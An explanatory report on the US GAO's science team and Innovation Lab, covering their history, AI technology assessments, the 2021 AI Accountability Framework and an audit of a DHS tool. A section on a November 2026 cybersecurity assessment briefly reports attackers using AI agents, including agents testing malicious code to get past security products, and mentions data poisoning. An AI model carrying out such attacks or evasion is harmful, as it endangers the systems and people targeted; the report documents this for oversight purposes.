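# The GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team and Its Innovation Lab in Federal AI Oversight

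## Why GAO created the team and the lab, and what powers they have

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for the United States Congress. It belongs to the legislative branch, so the departments it examines have no authority over it. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after a commission set up by Congress recommends candidates, and only Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office. In January 2019, GAO combined its scientists, engineers and some of its auditors in a new team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). It set up the Innovation Lab, a small group of data scientists, within that team. Both later worked on federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI), though GAO's first plans for them mostly concerned other subjects.

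### What GAO can do, and where its powers stop

Nearly all of GAO's work begins with Congress. A law or committee report can mandate a study, or a member can request one in writing. Under its 2017 congressional protocols, GAO gives priority to mandates, then to requests from party leaders and senior committee members, then to requests from other members. In fiscal year 2018, according to GAO (2019), 97 per cent of the resources it spent on studies went to work that Congress had requested or required, and the Comptroller General chose the rest of the work. An agency's AI system can therefore go unexamined because no committee has asked about it.

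The United States Code's *General Duties and Powers* (2023) lets the Comptroller General investigate anything to do with the receipt and spending of public money, and evaluate any programme the government runs under existing law. Agencies must give GAO the information it requires. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to answer. After that, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress, and 20 days later can sue in federal court in Washington.

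GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute bars it from obtaining. The intelligence exception could keep GAO from reviewing some of the government's most sensitive AI. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over some internal deliberations and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

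These powers all let GAO find things out, but none lets it make an agency change what it does. GAO can only recommend changes and track whether agencies make them. Zach Graves (2021), in *Lincoln Testifies on Modernizing Congressional Oversight and S&T Resources*, cited GAO's own figures for 2020 showing that agencies carry out 77 per cent of its recommendations within four years but only half within two years, which is a long time in AI.

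GAO also does not regulate AI companies. It can subpoena someone outside the government only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. A company's contract to sell software to an agency may bring the company into an audit, but GAO has no comparable authority over what the company sells to the public.

STAA publishes audits and technology assessments. In an audit, GAO recommends fixes to a named agency. The agency has up to 30 days to comment on the draft, and GAO publishes the substance of those comments with its own response. In a technology assessment, GAO staff explain to lawmakers how a technology works, how mature it is, and what good or harm it might do. Persons told Congress in *Science and Technology* (2019) that an assessment may also include policy options, which are possible courses of action with the opportunities and challenges of each. GAO added these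 in 2019 after members of Congress and their staff asked for them. For example, its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11 options, including one that policymakers could give smaller companies better access to federal regulatory experts. GAO did not urge anyone to adopt that option, and no agency had to reply.

GAO treats technology assessments as independent of its oversight work and planned separate methods and standards for them. This matters when counting its AI reports as oversight, because an assessment may help a committee ask better questions, but GAO does not hold any agency to account by writing one.

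### From the Office of Technology Assessment to STAA

GAO took up technology assessment because Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agency that used to do it. The Congressional Research Service recounts this history in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (April 2020). During the 1960s, members complained that the scientists who advised them worked for the executive branch, and sometimes for the programmes seeking funding. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Congress created OTA that year so that it would have its own source of advice.

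OTA published about 750 documents in 23 years, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Critics said its reports were slow and some were biased, but their main objection was that other bodies did the same work. A new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995, and the office closed that September. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so in principle an appropriation would bring it back. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final act included no money for it.

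Meanwhile, at Congress's direction, GAO began a pilot technology assessment programme in 2002. That November it issued its first assessment, on the use of biometrics for border security. Others followed on cybersecurity, wildfires and cargo containers. In 2008 Congress made the programme permanent and let GAO spend up to $2.5 million on it, and GAO created the post of chief scientist. Output stayed low, at roughly one assessment a year. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 from 2002 to 2019.

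Then the appropriators, the legislators who write the spending bills, stepped in. In the conference report on the fiscal 2019 bill for the legislative branch, they encouraged GAO to create a new office for science and technology and to report back with a plan. GAO launched STAA on 29 January 2019. In GAO's *Our New Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team* (2019), the announcement posted that day, it gave the team four tasks:

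- technology assessments and technical services for Congress
- audits of federal science and technology programmes
- best practices in engineering, including how to estimate costs and schedules and judge whether a technology is ready
- an "audit innovation lab" to try out new analytical tools

The plan for STAA came after the team's launch. It is dated 10 April 2019, although GAO has since dated it to March. It shows that much of STAA was regrouped from existing parts of GAO. Two of its four groups came from the centre for science and engineering, the group that audits science programmes came from the natural resources and environment team, and the lab was new. These functions had 49 staff in total. GAO aimed for 70 by the end of the fiscal year and thought it might eventually need 100 to 140.

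From the start, STAA shared GAO's technology work with a separate Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, which expected to reach about 175 people in the same year and already covered the privacy risks of AI. A GAO report about AI is therefore not necessarily STAA's work.

### What the Innovation Lab was for

GAO's plan gave the lab four areas: advanced analytics, data science, research on the security of information systems, and emerging technologies. AI appears by name only under emerging technologies, where the lab was to monitor those "relevant to financial auditing". The lab was meant to give auditors better tools, and its listed areas did not include checking other agencies' AI.

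GAO's *Our Innovation Lab* (2019), a blog post of 29 October, has the same emphasis. It introduced Taka Ariga as the lab's director and the agency's first chief data scientist. The main example was Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Other GAO teams had predicted more than a trillion dollars of improper Medicare payments over the next decade. Auditors usually looked for such payments within one set of data, but the lab would let them search several large sets at once and find, for example, payments that continued after a patient had died. In the longer term, GAO imagined using machine learning on the Treasury's accounts to catch every improper payment without sampling. These were still plans when the post was published, and Ariga was hiring.

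A few weeks later, on 5 December, Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist and one of STAA's two managing directors, told a House committee that the lab would also "explore algorithmic accountability". That goal later led to GAO's 2021 framework for auditing AI.

### Was GAO the right home?

In the same conference report, the appropriators also ordered an outside study of whether Congress needed a separate science agency. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise governments on management, conducted the study. The panel's staff interviewed 127 people, and its report, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*, is dated 31 October 2019.

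The panel listed six kinds of support that Congress needs: quick answers, access to outside experts, personal consultation, short- to medium-term reports, technology assessments, and horizon scanning (spotting technologies before they become pressing). It found modest gaps in expert access, consultation, and short- to medium-term reports, and a clear gap in horizon scanning, which no agency claimed as its job. The panel was less clear about technology assessments. Its table shows no gap there and names GAO as the provider, but its recommendation to GAO lists them among the gaps to fill.

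The panel weighed three options: strengthening the existing agencies, creating a new one, or strengthening the existing ones and adding a small advisory office. It chose the third, under which GAO would build up STAA and a new Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would handle horizon scanning and help committees recruit experts. The panel also wanted an independent review after 24 months.

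Several interviewees doubted that GAO had the right culture for technology assessment. Auditors look back at what an agency did and measure it against a standard, whereas assessors must look ahead and devise alternatives. They also worried that STAA's scientists, who worked on both audits and assessments, would have too little time for the assessments. GAO officials acknowledged the staffing problem and promised guidance that would give assessments priority. They rejected the concern about culture, saying that GAO had begun in 1921 by checking payment vouchers and had taught itself to evaluate whole programmes in the 1970s.

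Persons gave much the same answer in December at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, recorded in *Experts Needed* (2020). He said STAA had passed 70 staff and meant to reach 140, about the size of OTA when it closed. The other witnesses were harder to satisfy. Michael McCord, a member of the Academy's panel, wanted GAO to separate STAA's experts from its auditors as far as possible, because people might not speak freely to someone who could later criticise them in an audit. This is a good argument against the way GAO had built STAA, with assessors and auditors together in one team, though GAO saw that mixture as a strength.

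Peter Blair, a former OTA official then at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, complained that GAO used fewer outside experts than OTA had, that it relied mainly on internal review, and that most of its assessments did not answer a formal request from the committee responsible for the subject. Persons disputed the last point, citing nearly a dozen committees that had asked for GAO's work. Representative Bill Foster said that requests from junior members tend to drop off the list, which follows directly from GAO's order of priorities.

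Accounts differ on whether the Academy seriously considered bringing OTA back. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Academy did not evaluate this option, because Congress had been building up GAO since 2002. McCord told the committee that the panel did assess it, but the reason he gave for not recommending it was mostly that Congress had declined to fund OTA for 25 years. That is a political judgement, and it leaves open which design would have worked better.

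### The case for more independence

Graves, whose think tank was then called the Lincoln Network, made the objection most fully in September 2021, in written testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress. He sat on STAA's advisory board and praised its growth, but complained about who controlled it. He wrote that GAO's "careful and risk-averse culture" might suit an audit office but did not suit a nimble science office or the computing needs of the Innovation Lab.

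He wanted STAA to have the kind of research independence that the Congressional Research Service has inside the Library of Congress. He also asked for STAA to have authority over its own hiring and purchasing, a separate budget line, an advisory board of members of Congress, and a Senate-confirmed science adviser to oversee it. The concern dated from the team's beginnings. *Testimony Before House Appropriators on Improving S&T Expertise in Congress* (2019), from the think tank now called the Foundation for American Innovation, describes STAA's main challenges as institutional. It was delivered eight days before the date on GAO's plan.

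Graves offered little direct evidence that the culture had done harm. He noted that only 69 per cent of GAO's staff were satisfied with their IT tools and that a web publishing project was struggling. These GAO-wide problems don't show that caution had stopped STAA or the lab from doing something useful.

A blunter critic, Matthew Mittelsteadt, wrote in November 2022 that GAO's research was "glacial", that it lacked dedicated experts, and that it had produced only five reports centred on AI. Replying in The Hill, Persons was convincing on staff, citing more than 140 hires since 2019. He also listed 48 assessments and short explainers, work with 23 committees, and training on AI oversight for more than 500 congressional staff. He was less convincing on AI reports. The finished AI products he named were four technology assessments and the accountability framework, which match Mittelsteadt's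 count of five, plus a Defense Department audit to which STAA had contributed. He gave no figures for how long a report took. Because Mittelsteadt's complaint was about capacity, Persons did not address Graves's question of who runs STAA.

GAO gave its fullest answer in *Science and Technology* (March 2025), where it declared the Academy's four gaps "substantially closed".

| Kind of support | Academy's finding, 2019 | GAO's answer, 2025 |
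|---|---|---|
| Access to outside experts | Modest gap | The Polaris Council, a group of outside advisers, with more initiatives to come |
| Consultation | Modest gap | Technical consultations, "ambassadors" to individual members, monthly science events |
| Short- to medium-term reports | Modest gap | 53 two-page Science & Tech Spotlights |
| Horizon scanning | Gap | The *On the Horizon* report series, the Innovation Lab and the Polaris Council |

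The Academy had recommended an independent review, but the House appropriators asked GAO itself to report on the gaps, so GAO was assessing its own work. Its claim is strongest on consultation. GAO counted more than 90 consultations in 2024, and it assigned the ambassadors to members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee, which partly addresses Foster's complaint. The claim is weaker on shorter reports. The Academy had described documents of three to twenty pages that lay out options, and a Spotlight is a two-page primer, though GAO had also begun to write shorter assessments. The claim looks generous on horizon scanning, since GAO had issued its first *On the Horizon* report only four months earlier.

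Two of Graves's milder proposals match what GAO later did. He had asked for regular briefings on emerging technology, and by 2025 GAO was running a series of expert talks in a House office building. He had also asked GAO to start more assessments on its own initiative, and GAO now says it often does, as with its 2023 assessment of fusion energy. It is hard to credit him for this, because Blair complained in 2019 that most assessments already lacked a formal committee request. There is less sign that his structural proposals were adopted. In 2025 GAO still described STAA as one of its own teams, under a managing director. Every item in GAO's answer to the Academy is a product, a service or a source of advice, and none gives STAA its own budget line or the power to hire for itself. There is no evidence that Congress has granted either.

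## The technology assessments of AI, 2019 to 2026

The technology assessment is the longest of the products that GAO matched to the Academy's list of gaps. By GAO's count, STAA published 32 of them between 2019 and February 2025, on subjects including wind energy, critical minerals and satellites. Those on AI began with drug development in December 2019 and had covered AI-assisted cyberattacks by November 2026. They explain a good deal, but it is harder to show that GAO anticipated developments or that anyone acted on the options it set out.

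### How GAO makes an assessment

Most assessments begin with a request from Congress, but GAO started *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023) under the Comptroller General's own authority, citing broad congressional interest in forecasting natural disasters. It began work in August 2022 and published the report 16 months later. Staff limited the assessment to machine learning, the kind of AI in which software learns patterns from data, and to models of severe storms, hurricanes, floods and wildfires. They left out seasonal forecasts and long-term climate models.

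They then read peer-reviewed articles and other reports, and interviewed people in government, industry, universities and professional bodies. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine helped them convene a meeting of experts, who are named in an appendix. A chapter near the end covers comments from agencies and experts. Peter Blair had complained in 2019 that GAO relied mainly on internal review, but this report had some outside review.

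GAO staff conduct assessments under the agency's Quality Assurance Framework, which requires them to gather enough appropriate evidence to meet their objectives and to discuss the limits of their work. For the hazard report, GAO listed other people's research and opinions as evidence, and no tests of its own. This is a sensible way to brief a legislature, but it limits the quality of an assessment to what outsiders publish or agree to tell GAO. That limit mattered little when the outsiders were weather forecasters, but it became important later, when GAO needed information from AI companies.

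GAO found that forecasters already used a few machine learning models routinely, including one that may give earlier warning of severe storms. Others were close to routine use, and some needed years of further work. Machine learning could replace slow parts of traditional models and make better use of past data. But it performed worse where observations were sparse, as in many rural areas, and forecasters hesitated to rely on algorithms they did not understand. Academic researchers told GAO that some companies building these models did not fully understand the data or the weather they were modeling.

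The report ends with five policy options. One is to ease the pay limits that make it hard for agencies to hire machine learning specialists, which would require bigger budgets or cuts elsewhere. Another is to close gaps in weather data and share more of it, which would cost money and might create security risks. The fifth is to continue existing efforts without adding new ones. GAO includes this "status quo" option to show what might happen without new action, and in this report it warns that existing efforts might not be enough.

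### Health care and forensic science

GAO produced its three health care reports with the National Academy of Medicine, a nonprofit adviser on health. The first covered machine learning in drug development, a subject GAO returned to in a September 2024 Spotlight. GAO reported there that about 70 drugs developed with some help from generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) were in clinical trials at the end of 2023, and that none had reached the market.

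GAO's November 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, covered AI tools for patient care in and outside clinics. Its first part is GAO's assessment, and its second is a publication by the Academy of Medicine. GAO asked how AI could help a health system under pressure from an ageing population and rising costs, according to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Issues Report On Artificial Intelligence In Health Care*. GAO concluded that the tools could supplement clinicians' work but raised ethical, legal, economic and social concerns. The report's last policy option was again to leave current efforts unchanged.

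GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (September 2022) examined diagnostic tools for certain cancers, diabetic retinopathy, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and COVID-19. Most of the tools worked from scans such as X-rays, and they could catch disease earlier and read medical data more consistently. GovForum's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a repost of GAO's summary, notes that doctors had generally not adopted them. One obstacle was that developers had to show that a tool worked in many different clinical settings. The low adoption is probably the most useful finding of the three reports for a legislator, because it distinguishes what a tool can do in development from what patients are getting.

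GAO's work on forensic algorithms came closer to oversight, because the users were often federal agents. In May 2020, in GAO's *Forensic Technology*, it described three kinds of software that federal law enforcement agencies mainly used:

- face recognition, which compares a photograph from an investigation with a database
- probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a DNA sample
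- latent print analysis, which searches a database for possible matches to a fingerprint and gives an expert a list of candidates

GAO's July follow-up, *Forensic Technology* (2021), found that forensic algorithms made many investigations faster and more objective, but that analysts had trouble interpreting and explaining the results, and that bias and misuse were risks. It offered three options: more training, standards for appropriate use, and more openness about how the algorithms perform in tests.

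In January 2024, GAO drew on both reports in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. It said that tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had found some of these algorithms very accurate and others less so. A police force choosing among many vendors could therefore end up with a poor algorithm, which is a good practical argument for the third option.

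### The generative AI series

In 2023 Senators Gary Peters and Ed Markey asked GAO for a detailed assessment of the potential harms of generative AI and how to reduce them. GAO responded with four reports over 13 months. Each report lists contacts from both STAA and the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, so the series is the work of both teams.

The first report, GAO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is a 12-page primer in question-and-answer form, published on 20 June 2024 after 11 months' work. It explains how generative AI differs from older systems that classify or predict, and why its makers need so much data and computing power. GAO reported that training one large model could take tens of thousands of processors running for months and cost several hundred million dollars. GAO interviewed eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and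 Stability AI. All had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI.

The primer includes a table of 25 models and what each could do as of April 2024, compiled from public information, though such a list dates quickly. GAO also described possible uses in software, business, education and health care, but did not confirm that the technology could do these things or judge how mature those uses were. It offered no policy options. The primer is clear and accurate enough for a reader new to the subject, but the senators had asked about harms, and it contains little more than short warnings about them.

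GAO worked faster on *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 22 October. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* dates the work from June to October and lists the same eight companies. This time GAO asked how developers try to make their models safe. They described benchmark tests, reviews by mixed teams of specialists before release, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies acknowledged in their own documents that models still gave wrong or biased answers and remained open to attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.

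GAO could not find out what was in the companies' training data. It had no general power to make them answer, and they gave it no details beyond the general descriptions they had already published. Many said only that the data came from the public internet. This is a serious gap because GAO also found that models trained on data from public sources are especially vulnerable to poisoning.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 22 April, has the same problem throughout its assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. According to International Energy Agency figures that GAO cited, data centres used about 4 per cent of US electricity in 2022 and might use 6 per cent in 2026. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to generative AI because companies generally did not report it. Most researchers had estimated only the energy use and carbon emissions from training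 models, and there were few estimates of water use.

GAO gave figures for AI's environmental effects, though it said the data were lacking. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* includes several of them. New data centres often needed 100 to 1,000 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 to 800,000 households. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 had emitted an estimated 552 metric tons of carbon, and training Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B had emitted 8,930. By one calculation, 250 million AI queries a day would use 1,100,836 gallons of water, or a little over a tablespoon per query. The water figure is less precise than it looks because it is an estimate based on other estimates.

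GAO named five risks and challenges related to human effects, including unsafe systems that give out false information or help people do harm. It declined to say how serious they were, explaining that the technology was changing too fast and that private developers did not disclose some key technical information. 404 Media also quotes GAO's warning that it could be hard to identify who was accountable if harm occurred.

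The options GAO then offered were mild for a report that had found so much missing:

| Area | Options besides the status quo | Drawbacks GAO noted |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Improve data collection and reporting | Companies may regard the data as proprietary |
| Environment | Encourage more efficient models and hardware | Companies may resist until they know the costs |
| People | Encourage use of AI frameworks, including GAO's own | Testing and outside review may be costly and still insufficient |
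| People | Share best practices and set standards | Agreement among many parties takes time |

GAO suggested that government could encourage industry to share environmental data, and that developers could provide it. Its summary does not list a legal requirement to do so as an option. Companies had already declined to publish these figures, so leaving the choice to them is unlikely to produce many more. GAO could have listed a requirement without endorsing it.

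Senator Edward Markey still praised the report in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2025), while noting that the request was nearly two years old.

### What agencies were doing with generative AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report dated 29 July, covers generative AI in federal agencies. It shifted GAO's focus from companies to agencies, which GAO has the power to examine. GAO calls the report the fourth in the series, but it is a performance audit, carried out under auditing standards from June 2024 to July 2025. GAO chose 12 agencies and counted the AI use cases in the inventories that 11 of them had to submit to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Defense Department is exempt, so the totals exclude its use cases.

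The 11 agencies listed 571 AI use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. About 61 per cent of the 282 were for internal support, such as drafting text or summarising reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs had begun a project to automate some medical imaging, and the health department was using the technology to search publications for polio outbreaks in places thought to be free of the disease.

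More than half of the 282 use cases had not yet reached the testing stage, since agencies had only proposed 84 and were still buying or building another 75. The remaining 123 included some that agencies had retired. The year-to-year comparison is also imperfect, because officials at the Energy Department and NASA said that a clearer definition of research had lowered their 2024 totals. GAO looked for duplicate and missing entries and judged the inventories good enough for "a general overview". The report describes benefits that agencies expected, but GAO did not measure whether the tools saved money or improved a service.

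Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies said existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could hinder the adoption of generative AI. Others mentioned a lack of money or technical resources, and officials at four said the technology changed so quickly that it was hard to write rules for it. OMB replaced its main guidance on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, three months before GAO published, and agencies were still adapting their policies. GAO set out to describe what agencies were doing. It made no recommendations and did not say whether any agency was managing generative AI badly.

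### Cybersecurity in November 2026

GAO's next big assessment of AI, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), appeared on 20 November and was again the work of more than one team. It lists Kevin Walsh of Information Technology and Cybersecurity as the first contact, followed by Karen Howard, an STAA director, and Jennifer Franks. EPTA, a network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology, names STAA as project leader in its project listing, *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, so STAA can fairly claim the report, though not alone.

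GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multiday meeting of experts. It found that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that some now use AI agents, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. It gave two examples from industry reports. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack that broke into devices with weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. In June, investigators described a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products to find ways past them.

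Defenders also benefit from AI, for instance when they use it to find flaws in source code or search large amounts of network data. But they have no widely accepted way to measure how good a generative AI system is at attack or defence. A security chief deciding whether to trust such a tool must rely mostly on the vendor's claims and the organisation's own trials.

GAO listed 16 policy options under four goals and called them "a menu of alternatives". Some are much firmer than those of April 2025, and would be easier for a committee to turn into a bill than a suggestion to encourage innovation. For example, organisations could require a person to authorise any consequential security action that an AI system starts. They could also bar autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs from important functions until someone has certified it, and keep a simpler rule-based system ready in case the AI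 fails.

### Was GAO early?

The Academy had found that no one was doing horizon scanning for Congress, and GAO later said it had largely closed that gap. The dates of GAO's AI publications only weakly support that claim.

Deepfakes, which are videos, recordings or images faked or altered with AI, are the best example of GAO covering a technology early. According to its 2024 primer, GAO published a Spotlight on them on 20 February 2020, well over two years before generative AI became widely known. In a March 2024 Spotlight on countermeasures, GAO warned that tools for detecting deepfakes worked poorly in practice and that exposing a fake may not stop it from spreading.

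GAO was late on generative AI as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and GAO dates its Spotlight on the technology to 13 June 2023, more than six months later. If the Spotlight took the typical three months, GAO started it around March, when ChatGPT was already famous. The first full report came almost 19 months after ChatGPT, and the one on environmental and human effects came nearly two and a half years after it, by which time Congress already knew that generative AI was important.

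GAO's timing on cyberattacks looks better. In June 2024 GAO warned that generative AI could help people of any skill level write malicious software. The attacker of February 2026 was a novice with commercial AI tools, although that attack relied on stolen passwords. GAO's Spotlight on malicious uses of generative AI, published on 15 December 2025, refers readers to an earlier Spotlight on AI agents. Both came out before the two attacks in the November 2026 report. Still, warning that criminals would misuse a popular tool was not a bold forecast, and GAO doesn't claim to make such forecasts. In *As Technology Reshapes the World, We Keep Congress Informed of Emerging Trends* (2025), GAO wrote of new technologies, "We can't predict these advancements," and promised to help Congress prepare instead.

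### Did anyone act on the options?

According to GAO, STAA's reports had included more than 120 policy options by March 2025 across all subjects, including AI. GAO gives no figure for how many of these options have been carried out, though it does for its recommendations.

There is no evidence that any law or agency action came from a policy option in one of the AI assessments. The closest match is GAO's suggestion in April 2025 that developers write acceptable use policies for their generative AI products. OMB ordered agencies, not developers, to write policies on acceptable use of generative AI, and it issued that order on 3 April, 19 days before GAO published its suggestion.

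Some of GAO's influence may have gone unrecorded. Many of the options are broad, and several repeat ideas that others had already proposed. If a police force gave its analysts more training in forensic software, it would be hard to tell whether GAO's 2021 report was the reason. GAO's staff also advise Congress privately, which is a more direct way to influence legislation than publishing options. GAO reports that during 2023 and 2024 they commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and the staff of five members. It also reports that they advised committee staff for six months on several important AI bills, but it does not name those bills or say what the advice changed.

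## The 2021 AI Accountability Framework and its use in audits

GAO can press an agency harder in an audit than in a technology assessment. But auditors need a standard to measure against, and in 2020 they had no agreed standard for AI. GAO published its own, the AI Accountability Framework, on 30 June 2021. Taka Ariga of the Innovation Lab was the contact for it, and he signed the foreword with Tim Persons and the head of GAO's strategic planning office.

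### The problem GAO wanted to solve

Several sets of AI principles already existed. The Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, and an executive order that December gave federal agencies nine. Forty-six countries had signed up to another five from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. GAO found little information on how to turn these principles into something an outsider could check. In *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from the defence technology association AFCEA, Ariga complained that telling people to do no harm does not help a programme manager or data scientist with their daily work.

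Auditors also had trouble seeing how an AI system reached its results. The software might be too complex for anyone to follow, or the vendor might keep its workings secret. Some auditors also lacked the skills. At a GAO forum, one participant said cybersecurity auditors understood security and compliance but needed data scientists to explain the algorithms.

GAO decided that auditors should examine the records about a model as well as the model itself. They would look at what the agency wanted from the system, what data went into it, how staff tested it and who monitored it. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, an assistant director in STAA, told AFCEA that documentation was the key audit method for AI, because auditors cannot re-create what an AI system did as they can with older, static models.

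### How GAO made the framework

GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021. Staff conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. On 9 and 10 September 2020 the Comptroller General brought together 23 experts from 20 organisations, including federal managers, auditors, and people from companies, universities and nonprofits. Staff then listed the practices these sources had described, and designated one a "key practice" only if at least two independent sources called it important for implementing an AI system. Staff also compared the practices with existing federal standards for auditing and internal control.

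Requiring only two sources is a weak standard, because meeting it shows that experts were recommending a practice, but not that AI systems work better when agencies follow it.

To validate the practices, GAO sent a draft to the forum's participants and had its own experts review it. GAO's summary calls this "independent validation", which overstates the review's independence, since the participants had supplied many of the ideas. GAO could have learned more by trying the practices on a few real systems first, but it doesn't mention any such trial in describing its methods.

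Ariga told AFCEA that the framework was the first of its kind to turn these aspirations into procedures and questions. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, written for government auditors around the world, also called it the first of its kind. The claim is a little strong, because the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had published a paper on auditing machine learning in October 2020. GAO cites that paper several times, including on testing a system's accuracy for each demographic group.

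### The 31 practices

The framework has four principles, each with two groups of key practices:

| Principle | Number | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Organisation: clear goals, roles and responsibilities, values, workforce, stakeholder involvement, risk management | System: specifications, compliance, transparency |
| Data | 8 | Building the model: sources, reliability, categorisation, variable selection, enhancement | Running the system: dependency, bias, security and privacy |
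| Performance | 9 | Components: documentation, metrics, assessment, outputs | Whole system: documentation, metrics, assessment, bias, human supervision |
| Monitoring | 5 | Continuous monitoring: planning, drift, traceability | Continued or wider use: ongoing assessment, scaling |

For each practice, GAO lists audit procedures and questions to consider. The procedures usually consist of collecting and reviewing certain documents and interviewing the people involved.

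Practice 2.2, on the reliability of the data used to build a model, shows how this works. The auditor first considers four questions:

- Are the data accurate, complete and valid?
- Do they represent the people the system serves?
- How does the agency make sure they are adequate and relevant, without collecting more than it needs?
- What has the agency done to correct any problems?

The auditor then collects the agency's own reliability assessments, records of where the data came from, a list of corrections, and samples of the training data. Next, the auditor checks the samples and analyzes them statistically to see whether they support the agency's assessments. Finally, the auditor interviews the people who manage the data, along with lawyers, social scientists, and civil liberties advocates.

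Validity is probably the easiest of these qualities to miss. GAO describes a tool used in American health care to identify patients who needed extra help. Its developers used health care spending to estimate need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the tool gave them lower risk scores and overlooked some who would have benefited. The tool would have been biased even if every spending figure had been correct, because spending was the wrong measure of need.

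### The Homeland Security audit

GAO began its first audit based on the framework in September 2022, under the Comptroller General's own authority, and published it in February 2024, more than two and a half years after the framework. Candice Wright, an STAA director, told Federal News Network that the audit was "a first attempt". She signed the report with Kevin Walsh of the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, so it was joint work between the two teams.

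The audit covered Automated Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Detection, a tool at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA runs a system that shares reports of cyber threats between governments and companies in real time. These reports can contain names, email addresses or other personal details unrelated to the threat. The tool flags such details so that an analyst can remove them.

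GAO chose 11 of the 31 practices. It wanted them to cover all four principles, suit an early stage of AI adoption and be highly relevant to this tool. It then rated CISA on a five-step scale, from fully implemented to not implemented:

| Key practice | Rating | What GAO recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | Nothing |
| Specifications | Fully | Nothing |
| Compliance | Fully | Nothing |
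| Human supervision | Fully | Nothing |
| Clear goals | Mostly | Measure progress towards every goal |
| Component documentation | Mostly | Document how CISA optimises the tool's elements |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | Define them for everyone who oversees the tool |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | Set specific procedures and frequencies |
| System documentation | Minimally | Document test methods, limitations and fixes |
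| Data sources | Not | Document where the data came from |
| Data reliability | Not | Assess the data's reliability and document it |

These are seven of GAO's eight recommendations. The other was that DHS should verify the entries in its public inventory of AI use cases.

DHS agreed with all eight recommendations, but GAO still listed all of them as open in February 2026, two years after the audit. DHS may have made progress that the list did not show, because GAO updates the status only after confirming what an agency has done. This is still a poor result because agencies usually carry out about half of GAO's recommendations within two years, and most of these eight only asked CISA to write things down.

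### Why the data practices failed

CISA failed on data reliability because it had no evidence to show. Its officials told GAO that they knew of no reliability assessment by staff or contractors. DHS first developed the tool in 2015, the people involved were no longer available, and CISA kept records for only three years. Officials thought the training data might have included made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers, but they could no longer access it. They still considered the data adequate for the job.

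GAO rated a practice "not implemented" when an agency provided no evidence that it had addressed any of the relevant questions. The rating therefore means that CISA could not show its data were reliable, though they may have been. The criticism is still fair, because claims about data can't be checked if the data weren't kept. DHS promised to document the sources of the data, but it is hard to see how CISA could do that properly without finding the old records or rebuilding the tool with new data.

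DHS officials objected to some of GAO's expectations. One senior official said that the department had followed its existing processes, which did not require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than the federal guidance on AI. GAO answered that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022, and that DHS's own AI strategy required continual checks on performance. CISA officials also said they did not write separate monitoring plans for small components like this one. GAO again pointed to the strategy, which called for DHS to monitor its AI systems regularly for bias and error. GAO's position is stronger because it was holding DHS to DHS's own commitments.

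### What the audit left out

GAO did not report how often the tool misses personal information. It based its ratings on documents and interviews. CISA gave GAO five test reports, but only two concerned this tool. One covered the human review function, and the other recorded tests that CISA ran after the version in question had gone into use.

Some practices in the framework would have brought GAO closer to an answer. Under practice 3.3, for example, auditors collect the software code and run test cases through the model. GAO left that practice out of the 11 it used, along with those on bias, drift and the performance of the whole system. It also left out the practice on data security and privacy, though it looked at privacy law under the practice on compliance.

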